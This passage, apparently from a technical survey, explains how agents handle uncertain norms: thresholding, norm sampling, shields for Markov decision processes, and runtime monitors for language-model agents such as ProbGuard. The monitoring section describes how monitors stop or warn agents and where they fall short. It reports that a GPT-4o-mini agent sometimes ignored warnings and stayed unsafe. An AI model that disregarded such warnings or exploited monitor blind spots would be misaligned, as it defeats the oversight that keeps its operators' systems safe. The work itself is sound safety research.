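Averaging over every possible set of norms takes too long when there are many candidates, so the agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm whose probability exceeds a fixed limit and ignores the others. With sampling, it draws a set of norms according to its beliefs, obeys them for a number of steps and then draws again. At a limit of 0.5, the robot ignores N1 and always takes the ward. If it samples before each delivery, it obeys N1 on about 30% of deliveries. A lower limit is safer when violations are serious. Sampling helps an agent explore while it is still unsure.

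The agents learn by watching others. If another robot takes the corridor although the ward is quicker, this is evidence for N1. If a robot would take the corridor with probability 0.9 when N1 exists and 0.2 when it does not, one such observation raises the belief in N1 from 0.3 to about 0.66, and a second raises it to about 0.9. This calculation assumes that the other robots know the norms and plan to comply with them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be false, since the others may be guessing too. In their simulations, groups with different initial beliefs could settle on shared norms. This helps the agents cooperate, but the norms they settle on may differ from the hospital's actual rules.

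A checker should therefore keep the two kinds of probability separate. If the robot always goes through the ward and assigns N1 a probability of 0.3, its expected violation rate is 30%, but it breaks the rule on every trip if N1 exists and on none if it doesn't. The robot could cautiously obey every norm that might exist, but if N1 and N2 are both candidates, it would never deliver. If the checker computes the result separately for each plausible set of norms, the hospital can see which rules it has to clarify.

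### Looking one step ahead

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to check the agent's choices while it runs. Neufeld places a normative supervisor between a trained agent and its actions. In each state, the supervisor uses the theorem prover described earlier to determine which actions comply, rather than to punish violations during training. The agent then takes the compliant action with the highest Q-value. If no action complies, it chooses among those that violate the norms as little as possible. Alcaraz builds on this work by training the agent with a supervisor that weighs arguments from several stakeholders for and against applying a norm.

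Neufeld's supervisor needs no transition probabilities, and the hospital can change the norms without retraining the robot. But the thesis acknowledges that the supervisor stops only actions that are immediately a problem.

N3 requires the robot to report after entering the ward and before arriving at g. Suppose we add a quiet rule that forbids reporting in the ward, and an action "halt" that keeps the robot in r forever. In s, "short" breaks no norm, because entering the ward is allowed. In r, reporting breaks the quiet rule and going breaks N3 if the robot arrives at g, so the supervisor would leave only "halt", which forfeits the delivery.

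Precomputed reachability prevents this. On the product MDP, the program deletes the actions that may violate a norm and computes the best probability of arriving on what remains:

| Action in s | Violation at this step | Best probability of lawful arrival afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| short | none | 0 |
| long | none | 0.875 |
| wait | none | 0.875 |

A shield is a program that uses such values to block or replace actions while the agent runs. If the requirement is 0.85, the shield removes "short" before the robot enters the ward. The values have to include the goal, because a robot that halts in the ward violates no norm, and a shield that enforced only the norms would allow "short". The shield also needs one of the progress rules described earlier to prevent the robot from waiting forever.

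A shield can use intervals too. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that a shield computed from worst-case values is sound for the real system, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned sets. For the robot under N1 with the intervals above, the worst-case value is 0.8125, so no action in s meets the requirement of 0.85. The hospital then has to collect more data, accept a lower requirement or leave the robot switched off.

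### When some violations are acceptable

Shields become harder to design if the requirement permits violations with a limited probability. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and then a final stretch on which it breaks down with probability 0.1. At each junction, it can take a safe path or a shortcut on which it also breaks down with probability 0.1. The hospital accepts a total breakdown probability of up to 0.2.

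A common type of shield compares each action with the safest alternative and might allow any action that at most doubles the lowest possible risk. Suppose that risk is 0.1 and the agent can take two shortcuts, each of which would raise it to 0.19 on its own. The shield allows both, but together they raise the risk to 0.271, more than double the lowest possible. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) therefore study shields that remember earlier choices.

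Their optimistic shield starts with the difference between the accepted risk and the lowest possible risk, which is 0.1 here, and subtracts the extra risk of each choice. The first shortcut uses 0.09, leaving 0.01. The second would add 0.081, which is 0.09 times the 0.9 probability that the robot gets that far, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst-case risk, 0.271, and allows a shortcut only after earlier cautious choices have brought the total below 0.2. It therefore blocks the first shortcut and allows the second. The robot's total risk is 0.19 under either shield.

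No shield can guarantee safety in every case without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose the robot is sent to one of two floors at random, with probability 0.5 each, and on either floor it can enter a ward or go around. The hospital permits entries with probability at most 0.5. A policy that enters only on the first floor meets this limit, as does one that enters only on the second. A shield that allows both policies also allows a third that enters on both floors and violates the limit, because each run visits only one floor and gives the shield no information about what the policy would have done on the other.

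The optimistic shield allows all three policies, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit is met. The pessimistic shield does, but it blocks entry on both floors. Heck and colleagues also build shields from records of past behaviour, adding permissions one at a time as long as the shield as a whole remains safe. Here, such a shield would permit entry on whichever floor came up first in the records. It may update these permissions between runs but not during one. If it could update them during a run, it could permit entry on the first floor in first-floor runs and on the second floor in the others, and the robot would always enter.

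In the experiments, the pessimistic shields were no more permissive than traditional shields that tolerate no avoidable risk. The shields built from records were safe and clearly more permissive. Their main drawback is that they can require many recorded choices.

### Monitoring language-model agents

For an agent controlled by a language model, there is usually no MDP to start from. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers becomes a state, and the program counts how often one state follows another. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that makes sense, so that those missing from the records aren't treated as impossible.

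While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For rules with deadlines, the program combines the chain with an automaton that counts down the remaining steps, as in the product construction.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini as a simulated household robot, with 30 recorded runs per task:

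| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 86% of the runs were safe but unsuccessful. The warning preserved most of the task completions but left one run in seven unsafe, because the agent can ignore it. Part of the problem is that the monitor computes only the probability of staying safe. A query for compliant reachability would also show when the agent can no longer finish its task safely.

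Calling PRISM took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during operation, the monitor can compute the probabilities for all states in advance and look them up. This reduced the delay to 28 milliseconds for 16 states and less than 50 milliseconds for 32.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe runs and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though the shortest warnings are useless in practice. At 0.5, three quarters of the safe runs triggered an alarm, and at 0.7 all of them did. Each check took about 100 milliseconds.

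The probabilities behind these decisions have no statistical guarantee. The household chains were learned from 30 runs, but an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would have required between 530 and about 100,000. Even that guarantee would cover only the learned chain's sampling error. More runs won't correct the model if the chosen facts leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour. A warning also changes the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned without warnings may no longer describe the agent after the first warning.

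Such work is still rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study in its collection, ProbGuard, that treats safety probabilistically. It also mentions AgentGuard, a system outside the collection that learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it continuously. The survey suggests writing requirements for LLM agents in PCTL, for example that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication must stay below 0.01.

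A monitor can't always be sure what has happened. For example, an agent that sends emails may rely on a detector for personal data that sometimes misses it. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the probability of a violation without assuming that such errors are independent. If two detectors each miss 2% of cases and a leak requires both to fail, the probability of a leak is 0.0004 when their errors are independent. But both may miss the same unusual emails, so the safe upper limit is 0.02. On standard tests for agents that use tools or a command line, Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.
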